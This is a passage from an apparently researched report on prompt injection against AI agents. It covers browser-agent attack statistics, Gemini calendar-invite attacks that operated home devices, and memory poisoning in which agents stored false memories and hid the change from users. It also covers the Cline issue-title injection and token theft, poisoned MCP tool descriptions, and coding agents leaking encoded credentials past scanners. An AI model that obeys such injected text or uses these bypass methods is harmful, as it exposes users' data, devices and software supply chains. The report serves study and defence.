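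The computer-use results are better evidence of progress. The February percentages for Opus 4.6 correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so Anthropic probably used a test of the same size as in September, when attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one scenario. Even if the attacker changed somewhat between the two tests, this is a large improvement in seven months.

The safeguards account for much of the gain in browsers. In November 2025 Anthropic tested four models with both its old and new safeguards. Under the old safeguards, switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 cut the attack success rate from 10.7% to 7.6%. Giving Sonnet 4 the new safeguards cut it from 10.7% to 2.0%. A browser agent's security can therefore improve or worsen a great deal while the model stays the same.

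By September 2026 the safeguards for browsing had two layers, which Anthropic calls auto mode when they run together. Probes inspect what a web page or other tool returns before the model acts on it, and a classifier checks the model's proposed action and can block it. An attack has to get past both, which helps most when the layers fail on different attacks. The coding results give some reason to doubt that they do, although those results involve only the probes. With the stronger attacker, the probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that worked on Opus 5 but only a fifth of those that worked on Sonnet 5. Either the probes work less well alongside Sonnet 5, or attacks subtle enough to work on that model also tend to get past the probes.

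### When an older model answers

Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 resisted browser attacks best of the four models, although it is the least capable. One reason is that an attacker who faces Fable 5.1 may be attacking Opus 4.8. To guard against a different danger, Fable models have classifiers that detect requests about hacking or biological weapons. When one of these triggers, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead.

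In the browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Opus 4.8 had taken over in 11% of attempts, and 20 of the 29 successes were against it. Attacks therefore succeeded roughly 17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and about 0.9% of the time when Fable 5.1 answered for itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus 4.8, since the testers had developed the attacks on its immediate predecessor. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, every success against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a breach. However, the hacking classifier had let those requests through, so they may have contained the milder attacks.

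*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that users should be able to let a task fail instead of having it passed to a more vulnerable model. That seems right for an agent with access to someone's email. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact. The difference in vulnerability also depends on the test. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered.

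### The same model under a stronger attack

The largest jump in the table came from changing the attacker while the model stayed the same. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which it trains on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. The old version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of coding attacks on Opus 5. A new version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. The probes brought this down to 18.21%, but with 200 attempts the attacker still got through at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

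Anthropic calls the new attacker a stress test and thinks its conditions are much easier than those real attackers face. Shade practises on the same scenarios Anthropic then tests it on, whereas someone attacking a stranger's agent does not know the setup and is more likely to be discovered with each failed attempt. These differences are a good reason not to expect 90% in ordinary use, but they cannot explain the rise, because the old figure came from an attacker with the same advantages. Much of the earlier resistance was only to attacks the old Shade had learned.

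Gray Swan's public benchmark changed in the same way. The Decoder reported that in July 2026 attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, the lowest of any model shown. In September the rate was 4.8%, but the results then covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and reflected the switch to older models for the first time. Fable 5.1 did best on the new version, with rates of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15.

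The attacks in this benchmark come from public competitions. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models they target, so for fairness Anthropic reports results only for models they had no chance to target. A new model's score therefore measures its resistance to attacks written for other models. Anthropic notes that models typically do worse on the benchmark once they have been in a competition.

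Simple mistakes can also affect comparisons between releases. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had let Claude 5 models reason first, because a default setting had changed. The September figures correct this. In the computer-use test, 3.57% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded when the model did not reason first, compared with 0.18% when it did.

### What repeated attempts reveal

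The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with a single strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts, and 63% with a hundred.

If each attempt were independent, like a new roll of the dice, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)^k.

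This gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the published figure, and 99% for a hundred, which is far above the published figure. After a hundred attempts, the attacks had still failed in over a third of the cases.

The gap shows that the attempts were not independent, most likely because some cases are much harder to attack than others. For example, if attacks never succeed in 37% of cases and each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the rest, then a single attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time overall, ten attempts succeed in 34% of cases, and a hundred succeed in 63%. These figures almost exactly match Gray Swan's measurements. Many other models would fit the three numbers equally well, so they don't establish that 37% of cases are permanently safe. The US government's test also suggests that attempts were not independent. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every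 attack would have succeeded within 25 attempts, but a fifth still failed.

This is mildly good news for a single user, because repeated attempts help an attacker less than the simple formula predicts. It is less reassuring across many users because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. If failures were independent at 4.7%, about 47 of the thousand agents would obey it. If failures cluster, most such emails will trick almost no agents, and a few will trick a large share of the agents that read them. The average rate can be the same in both cases, but the second is much more useful to an attacker who can test an email on their own copy of the agent before sending it.

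### What no successes in 129 scenarios shows

The claim that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for browsers rests on the July result. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. A true rate above zero can easily produce such a result. If an attacker would succeed in a share p of scenarios like these, the chance of seeing no success in 129 of them is (1 − p)^129. This falls to 5% when

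p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023.

The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 2.3%. An agent that failed in one scenario out of 50 would still have had a 7% chance of a perfect score. The September test, with no successes in 110 scenarios, gives a slightly higher limit of 2.7%. Each scenario had ten attempts, but the 1,100 attempts do not lower the limit tenfold, because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

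Even the 2.7% bound assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations in question. Anthropic's staff selected them, and chose environments in which the model was certain to encounter the attack. That makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, where most pages contain no attack. But the September attacks had been developed against an older model and did not adapt to the ones under test, so the bound does not apply to an attacker who develops attacks against Opus 5 with auto mode on.

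### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering, which people have learned to resist but have not ended. It said the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. This agrees with David C's argument that a language model has no separate channel for instructions. In August 2025, the security specialist Bruce Schneier had written that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks", in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted.

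Eleven months later, assessments were more optimistic. Willison (2026) reports that Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said that this excited him more than its other scores. The LessWrong commentary on Fable 5.1, under the heading "Prompt Injection Is Approaching Solved", said that people could in practice assume their agents would not fall for an injection. It added that this might change at any time, and that a 0.1% failure rate is still very different from zero for anyone attacked a thousand times.

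The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests, because injection can be rare in tests, as the optimists reported, even if no one can rule it out, as OpenAI said. A rate low enough for users to ignore, the way most people accept a small risk of card fraud, would be a real achievement. The optimists' claim depends on whether the rate stays low when people are trying to break this particular product.

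The measured resistance has not held up well so far. In a test separate from the browser evaluation, an outside company hired by Anthropic attacked Opus 5 in auto mode in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts each, and none succeeded. In August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported that a targeted attack on Anthropic's coding agent, with the same model and auto mode on, had succeeded 60 to 80% of the time. The sample was small, and a coding agent can do things that a browser agent cannot, so this does not refute the browser result. But the attack began when the user asked for a summary of a website, which people also ask of browser agents. The two auto mode results are compatible, because the company used a set of prepared attacks, while wunderwuzzi had studied the defence.

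Better results on the tested routes can also hide weaker resistance elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, states that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. However, it was more likely than earlier models to obey malicious instructions in text that users pasted into their prompts. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that pasted text is harder to handle because it arrives as part of the user's message, without the label that marks a fetched page as a tool's result. The requests in SearchLeak also arrived this way.

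Opus 5.5 was probably at least as safe as Opus 5 for a person who reads web pages through the agent, but it was less safe for a person who pastes in a stranger's email and asks for a reply. A company that let staff do both would have needed to know the difference before it upgraded. It had little time to find out, because Anthropic released Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between late July and early November 2026. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a gain for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small and fast model, but no one could have predicted either that gain or the loss in Opus 5.5 from the figures for the release before.

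## Consumer assistants: acting in the home and remembering instructions

Consumer assistants such as Google's Gemini read personal email, keep calendars, open phone apps and operate household devices. Many also store facts about their users for use in later conversations. An attacker who injects instructions into such an assistant may be able to operate devices in the victim's home, or leave an instruction in the assistant's memory that affects its answers for months.

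### From a calendar invitation to a window

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attacks on Gemini's web and mobile applications and on Google Assistant, most of which the researchers demonstrated on their own accounts. According to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), they raised the window shutters, turned on the boiler and controlled the lights in a flat in Tel Aviv. The researchers believed they were the first to cause physical effects by attacking a generative AI system.

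Gemini had a central model, the orchestrator, which planned the work and handed tasks to specialised agents. The Calendar agent could read and edit events, the Home agent could operate connected devices, and the Utilities agent could open apps on Android phones. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent returned only its output. Google intended these limits to stop one agent from triggering another.

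The attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, the event could appear in the calendar before the victim accepted it. When the victim later asked Gemini about the week's events, the Calendar agent returned their titles, including the attacker's instructions, to the orchestrator, which was the only component that could start the Home agent.

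The instructions told Gemini to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then open the window. Gemini listed the events, the user thanked it, and the orchestrator called the Home agent. Wired reports that this delay got around Google's existing safeguards, and that Johann Rehberger had first demonstrated the technique against Gemini in February 2024. Because of the delay, the action came right after a message from the user instead of right after Gemini read outside text. The delay also made the cause harder to spot, because few people would connect an opening window with a calendar entry they had asked about earlier.

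The researchers also used the Utilities agent to start a Zoom call that showed live video of the user, find the user's rough location, and send meeting titles to an outside server by including them in a web address.

Andy Wen, a security director at Google, objected that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add events to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of their attacks had used email subjects or document titles instead. This answers the objection for the Zoom call, which they also started by email, but not for the household attacks, which they demonstrated only with calendar invitations. They also pointed out that the stricter settings would let through invitations from a spouse, a colleague or a former friend, any of whom might be the attacker.

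### How the researchers rated the danger

Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk standard from the car industry. They took the impact of an attack to be the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. As they describe the invitation attack, it scores 3 for equipment (a laptop), 2 for expertise (a computing degree), 3 for opportunity (any time), 2 for knowledge (the victim's email address), 3 for preparation (under a day) and 2 for the victim's part (an everyday question):

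(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5.

A score of 2.4 or higher counted as "very likely". The researchers rated four attacks critical: opening windows, streaming video, stealing emails, and a worm that they described but did not release. They rated the attacks on the boiler and the lights high. In total, they rated ten of the 14 attacks high or worse, which is 71%, although the paper gives 73%.

"Very likely" here means easy to carry out. The rating does not measure how often people try such attacks or how often they succeed, and the researchers published no success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the Zoom version could reactivate whenever the user asked about events, but was not guaranteed to. The rating is compatible with Wen's statement to Wired that real-world prompt injections were "exceedingly rare".

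The researchers then estimated the risk with a full set of safeguards in place, assuming that an attacker would need expert knowledge, a cluster of graphics processors and months of work. This reduced the likelihood score to 7/6, or 1.17, just below the 1.2 upper limit for "unlikely", and the critical attacks fell to medium risk. One more point on any of the six factors would have raised them to high risk. The improvement therefore depends on a guess about how hard the safeguards are to beat, and most of the defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked were weaker than reported.

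### What Google changed

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and presented them publicly in August. In a statement printed with the paper, Google said it now required the user's explicit approval for potentially risky operations, including controlling devices and actions that cross from one application to another. It also said it had improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google's staff reran the researchers' prompts, and many variations of them, to check the fixes. Google called the attacks "theoretical" in the statement, although the researchers had filmed them on its live products.

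Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) adds that Gemini surrounds outside content with reminders to keep to the user's task and notifies users when it blocks something. In Microsoft's terms, the reminders and the classifier are probabilistic defences, while a confirmation rule is deterministic for the actions it covers.

Gavish (2026) reports in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google now keeps these rules in a central policy engine. Google can change a rule there faster than it can retrain a model, but someone has to check the rules whenever Gemini gains a tool or a new kind of device. Gavish also reports, without giving rates, that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful.

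### Companies that write to other people's assistants

Gemini's record of a conversation lasts only for that session, but its Saved Info feature carries facts and preferences into later ones. Rehberger had already shown in February 2025 that an injection could write to Saved Info. Nassi and colleagues rated this attack low, and the least severe of their 14, because they judged the harm of showing someone disinformation to be slight. That probably underrates the attack, since a false memory can affect every later answer on its subject, including answers about money or health.

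Businesses were soon using the method. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant promotional memories. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, much as SearchLeak's link did. In these cases, the companies had combined the request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Visitors got the summary, so they had little reason to read the rest of the request.

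All 31 were real businesses, in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts put whole advertisements into memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate such buttons and are promoted by their makers as a way to "build presence in AI memory". It also warned that an assistant told to trust a website might also trust comments that strangers post there.

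Microsoft found that companies were trying to influence assistants this way, but it did not measure how many attempts succeeded, so its findings do not show how many assistants now hold such memories. It said that results differed between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked. A search of email also misses buttons on web pages that nobody linked to in a message.

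### A false memory from one email

Users had to click the buttons, and anyone who inspected the link could read the request. In July 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested a less visible method in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They sent a single email to personal agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can check a user's inbox on a timer. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored a false memory, did not reveal this in its reply, and acted on the memory in a later session.

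They trained a small language model to write the emails by practising on an imitation agent. The model earned more reward when the agent saved the false memory in a file that it loads in every session, and when the agent's reply didn't reveal the change. In 56 test cases against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, the emails succeeded 87.5% of the time when the agent checked the inbox in the background and 75.0% when a user had asked for the check. Against an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were lower, at 71.4% and 48.2% respectively. Simple handwritten injections never succeeded against either model.

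Existing defences did little to prevent these attacks. A detector that inspected incoming emails missed 92% of the attacks, and a monitor that reviewed OpenClaw's actions afterwards missed 93%. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside text still stored the false memory in 49% of cases.

These rates overstate the danger of an arbitrary false memory, because the researchers drafted 200 cases and kept only the 108 in which a memory planted by hand changed GPT-5.4's behaviour as intended. They also assumed the email would get past the spam filter, and did not test the Claude 5 models. Even so, the attacker had only one attempt, no access to the victim's agent and no knowledge of which model it used.

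### Finding and removing a poisoned memory

Restarting the assistant clears the current conversation but not the memory, which is stored in a separate file or database. The software loads the entry into the prompt at the start of the next session, or retrieves it later when it seems relevant. In *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, Leong (2026) tested six defences on nine open-source models against an attack in which agents took instructions from a document, stored them, and carried them out in later sessions. Four of the defences left the attack about as successful as it was with no defence.

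Replacing the model leaves the entry in place for the same reason. A new model may be less likely to act on it. The models Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes stored bad security advice and later declined to follow it. But if the operator keeps the memory store, the new model receives the old model's false entries as established facts about the user.

Someone therefore has to find the entry and delete it. Microsoft advises people to check the saved memories in their assistant's settings and delete any they don't remember creating. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. It has published queries that organisations can use to search email and Teams messages for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted".

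Such searches can find the buttons, but they would miss emails like those in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which contain no link to an assistant. Reading the list works best for crude entries. An advertisement for a sales platform stands out, but a false preference in the same style as the genuine ones may not, and Zhang and colleagues rewarded their attacker for that resemblance. OpenClaw keeps its memories in readable text files, while some other systems use databases that are hard to inspect without special tools. After the user deletes a memory, the assistant may store it again if it rereads the original email or invitation, so the user needs to remove that source as well.

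Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from. An owner could then delete everything that came from a particular email, without judging each entry by its wording.

### Asking the user first

Google's main response to the household attacks was to have the assistant ask the user before acting. "Sometimes there's just certain things that should not be fully automated", Wen told Wired. This is a good remedy for the window attack even if people read carelessly, because someone who has just said thank you for a list of meetings does not expect a question about the window, and the surprise alone should make many people refuse.

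Confirmation is weaker when the attacker's action resembles what the user wanted. Someone clearing out a calendar, for example, may approve deleting an event they meant to keep. Neither of Google's accounts of its defences reports how often people approve a request that an attacker caused, so the safeguard's effect on real users is unknown. Nassi and colleagues argued that users cannot be expected to make up for a system's flaws, since most are not security experts. Their risk estimate therefore left out a countdown that would give users a few seconds to cancel an action.

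They did include confirmations, and proposed a way to ask for fewer of them. The assistant would work out its next action twice, with and without the outside content, and consult the user only if the results differed. This would catch the window attack. It would also interrupt many legitimate tasks, such as adding the dates in an email to a calendar, because the correct action depends on what the email says.

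Software also has to check that the approval came from the user. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports Manifold Security's finding that the Claude for Chrome extension waited for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that a person had made it. Another browser extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. In "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently.

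Telling users afterwards is less effective than asking them beforehand. Zhang and colleagues repeated their attack with a cautious user, who told the agent to report what it had checked and done:

| Agent and model | Memory stored, ordinary request | Memory stored, report requested | Full success, ordinary request | Full success, report requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 67.9% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
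| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 94.6% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Full success fell so far because the attack rarely stayed hidden. But except with Sonnet 4.6, the agents still stored the memory in most cases, and the user would have had to notice the report and delete the entry.

Nassi and colleagues suggest barring the assistant from updating its saved memories after it has read outside data, a rule that does not depend on anyone paying attention. The rule would have blocked the email attack, but it would also prevent people from saving a detail from a message they have just received. It would not stop the "Summarize with AI" buttons unless the software also treated a request filled in by a link as outside data.

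Zhang and colleagues would instead have the agent ask before it stores anything sensitive. If the request showed the exact entry and who sent the email that led to it, the user would have specific information to judge. But personal agents do much of their work while their users are away, so requests would have to wait until they returned. A user who finds thirty requests waiting in the evening may well approve them all at once.

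## Coding agents: attacks through tools, comments and packages

Coding agents write, test and review software. Many run on a developer's computer and can ask the developer before doing anything risky. Others run unattended on a project's servers and start whenever somebody reports a bug or proposes a change. In February 2026, an unattended agent whose only job was to sort bug reports led to an unauthorised release of Cline, a popular coding tool.

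### From a bug report to the publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. Developers use it as an extension to code editors such as VS Code, or as a command-line program from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Its maintainers develop it on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, such as a bug report.

On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added an agent based on Claude to answer new issues. It ran on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a temporary computer and runs a prepared list of steps, called a workflow. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the agent was dangerous because any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, the workflow pasted the issue's title into the prompt, and the agent could run any command on its computer.

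Khan tried an injection on his own copy of the project. His title presented installing a package as a necessary first step, and Claude installed it in every attempt. Packages can include a script that runs during installation, so an attacker's program would run before the model could inspect it. Only 8% of Anthropic's browser attacks had succeeded against this model, Claude Opus 4.5, without safeguards. That figure was a poor guide to its behavior here, because a request to install software looks odd on a web page but is routine in a software project.

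The maintainers had not given this agent the means to publish anything. It could read the code and write to issues, and the only secret it could access directly was a key to Anthropic's service. The tokens for publishing new versions of Cline belonged to a separate workflow that released a test version every night.

But the two workflows shared a cache, which stores packages so that they don't have to be downloaded again. A workflow cannot overwrite a cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then save altered ones under the same names. The nightly workflow would load the altered packages and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared the excess only once a day, which made this attack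 much harder.

Those tokens also worked for ordinary releases, because the editor marketplaces issue tokens to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used one npm package for both its nightly and ordinary versions. Cline required a maintainer to approve each ordinary release, but anyone who held a token could upload a version without that approval.

### An unanswered warning

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received nothing more than an automatic ticket number. Cline's website advertised compliance with SOC 2, a standard for auditing companies' security controls, and Khan remarked that one might expect such a company to monitor its security inbox. He published his findings on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company had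 left the report unaddressed for 39 days, and it removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of publication.

By then somebody had probably stolen the tokens. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity. An unknown person had opened it on 28 January with an injection in the title, then closed it five minutes later and renamed it "user error". The wording came from Khan's tests, which he had left visible in a public copy of the project while keeping his report private. Khan had also noticed that Cline's nightly workflow failed between 31 January and 3 February, in a way that his own tool for demonstrating cache attacks can cause. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief got the token, but the issue and the failed runs fit the route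 Khan described.

On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan that they had Cline tokens that still worked. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, although that page did not list the exposed one.

On 17 February somebody used this token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. The release stayed available for about eight hours, and npm recorded roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline then published a clean version and revoked the right token. Its audit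 found no unauthorised releases of the editor extension.

OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces the official advisory, which rates the incident as low severity because OpenClaw is not malicious. Bargury objected that the severity was "as high as it gets". Likhith pointed out that OpenClaw keeps running in the background, with wide access to files and commands. The low rating is defensible for what people downloaded, but it understates the breach. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration. If so, users escaped serious harm because the attacker chose a mild payload, and nothing in npm or Cline's release process would have stopped a worse one.

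### A new way into an old kind of attack

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) compares the Cline incident with two earlier ones. In December 2024 attackers used a badly configured GitHub workflow to publish malicious versions of a package from the AI company Ultralytics. In August 2025 malicious versions of the npm package Nx started coding agents on developers' computers with permission prompts turned off and had them search for credentials.

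Most of the Cline attack was equally conventional. Security specialists already knew about poisoned caches, overly powerful tokens and credentials that still work after a clean-up. The entry point was new. Outsiders had previously needed to contribute code, take over a maintainer's account or find a workflow that ran their code, but here one sentence in an issue title was enough. Cline concluded that its setup was equivalent to giving every GitHub user access to a command line.

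The same attacker had tried an older version of this trick the day before. Bargury found that the account had targeted a test project of the software company New Relic, in which a workflow pasted the names of code branches into shell commands. A command placed in a branch name could then run without any AI. Programmers can fix that flaw much as they fix SQL injection, but Cline had no equivalent fix. Snyk advises against pasting users' text directly into prompts, but an agent that sorts issues still has to read their titles.

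### Tool descriptions as instructions

An attacker can also reach a coding agent through the tools its user has installed. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. A developer writes a server that offers tools, and any compatible application can use them. The server supplies each tool's name, the inputs it takes and a description in ordinary language. The application adds these to the prompt so that the model can decide which tool to call. Whoever runs the server can therefore put any text in a description, and the model will read it.

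The security company Invariant Labs describes two experiments with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). The company wrote a tool that supposedly added two numbers. In the tool's description, it included instructions for the model to first read a settings file and a private login key, then pass their contents to the tool in an extra input. Cursor followed the instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not display the key.

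For the other experiment, the researchers also connected a trusted tool for sending email. They changed the adding tool's description to say that all email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked Cursor to email somebody else, Cursor used the trusted tool but sent the message to the attacker. Cursor did not have to call the adding tool for the attack to work, because the tool's description was already in the prompt.

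Invariant Labs also warned that a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it. Some applications ask for approval only at installation, so a tool could work normally for weeks and then start redirecting email, while the user's log showed only calls to trusted tools. Willison called such attacks another case of the confused deputy. Invariant Labs sells security products for agents and gave no success rates, but the design it criticised is evident from how MCP works.

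### Secrets posted as comments

Cline had configured its own agent badly, but agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, were also vulnerable. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed attacks on all three, some of which he had worked on with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. The agents read text from GitHub, including issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* adds details of the repairs.

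| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | Where the secrets appeared | Company's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Comment on the pull request, or the workflow's log | Blocked one command and revised the documentation | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title and comments of an issue | Public comment on the issue | Added protective instructions to the prompt | $1,337 |
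| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue | File in a new pull request | Said it was looking into further restrictions | $500 |

Anthropic's agent, which looks for security flaws, posted the project's credentials as one of its findings. The attacker could read them on GitHub and needed no server to receive them. The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents could start automatically when an outsider opened a pull request or commented on an issue. For Copilot, a maintainer had to assign the issue to the agent, but GitHub's normal view did not show the hidden instructions. Not every project was exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows that run on outsiders' pull requests, although some projects change that setting.

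GitHub had put three further defences around its agent, and Guan got past them all. Software removed secrets from the environment where the agent ran commands, but other processes on the same computer still held them. A scanner searched the agent's work for anything that looked like a token, so Guan had the agent encode the tokens to avoid detection. A firewall restricted outgoing traffic to approved sites, but these had to include GitHub, and the tokens left through it. EchoLeak had exploited an approved Microsoft service in much the same way.

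The companies disagreed about what sort of problem this was. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, but said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan sent more evidence, it reopened the report and called the problem an architectural limitation. Guan agreed that the cause was architectural, but concluded that the companies should give such agents fewer tools and secrets. He noted that the command Anthropic had blocked was only one way to get at the credentials, though he had not attempted a full attack on the repaired version.

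The problem persisted after these repairs. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports later research on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's coding agents, running in the companies' own GitHub projects. In Anthropic's case, an injection in an issue again let the researchers run code and steal credentials. The companies shipped similar default settings to customers, who could have the same weakness without making any mistake themselves.

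### Which defences would have helped

Pinning, which means specifying an exact version instead of accepting the newest, would have protected Cline's users from version 2.3.0. Likhith recommends refusing any release less than two days old, a rule that StepSecurity sells as a product. This would also have worked, because Cline withdrew the bad release within eight hours. The waiting period depends on somebody else inspecting new releases in the meantime, as StepSecurity's monitor did.

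Invariant Labs recommends that applications store a hash of each approved tool description. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text does. The company later released a scanner, presented in *Introducing MCP-Scan*, that looks for altered or poisoned descriptions. A cryptographic signature would also establish who wrote the description. Hashes and signatures can both reveal a change made without the user's knowledge, but a dishonest developer can sign a malicious description, and a user can approve one without reading it. If the tool runs on somebody else's server, its code can also change while the description stays the same.

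Cline has replaced its permanent npm token with short-lived credentials. GitHub now confirms the release workflow's identity each time it runs, npm accepts that confirmation, and each release carries a signed record of the source code and workflow run that produced it. A short-lived credential stolen in January would have expired by 17 February. Permanent tokens are more useful to thieves, as the Salesloft Drift breach also showed. But according to Likhith, Cline's earlier legitimate releases had already used the new method. The version published with the stolen token lacked the signed record, which is partly what alerted StepSecurity. npm published it anyway because the permanent token still worked, so introducing the safer method had achieved little.

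Short-lived credentials would also not stop an attacker whose code is running inside the release workflow. The attacker could publish during that run, and the signed record would correctly name Cline's own workflow. Cline dealt with this separately by no longer using the shared cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials.

That change is part of the most promising defence, which is to separate the agent that reads strangers' text from whatever publishes the software. Cline had tried this by running the two in different workflows with different permissions, but the workflows shared a cache, which defeated the separation. Khan recommended also giving nightly versions their own package names and tokens, so that a successful attack on the nightly workflow could not reach ordinary users.

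He and Guan also recommended least privilege for the agent's tools. The permitted tools have to be narrow. Cline's workflow had a list of permitted tools, but the list included the command line. If an agent can only attach one of ten fixed labels to an issue, an attacker can get a bug mislabelled but cannot install anything. Such an agent also can't investigate a bug or write a helpful reply, so the maintainers would lose some of what they wanted. Cline has removed the agent and says any future automation will have read-only access and no command line.

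### Flaws without numbers

A flaw found in widely used software normally receives a number in the public catalogue, CVE. Organisations run scanners that compare their installed versions with the catalogue and report the ones that need updating. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies assigned a number to Guan's findings or published an advisory. Scanners that rely on the catalogue therefore could not flag the affected versions.

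Security advisories matter more for coding agents than for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft can repair for everyone at once. Many projects pin the version of the agent they use. Pinning protects them from a malicious update, but it also keeps a flawed version in place until somebody tells them to update. Without advisories, projects that pin versions as a precaution may be the last to get a repair.

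The companies had some reason to hesitate. The Next Web notes that there is no established procedure for disclosing such flaws and that the available remedies are only partial. A catalogue entry usually names the version that fixes the flaw, and Google's extra instructions may have made the attack less likely without making any version safe. This reason is weaker for Anthropic, which had made a specific change to its tool and could have said which versions lacked it. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, two months before Cline set up its agent. An advisory might not have reached Cline's maintainers, because it would have concerned a different Anthropic product, but it would have warned the public about the same combination of untrusted text and powerful tools.

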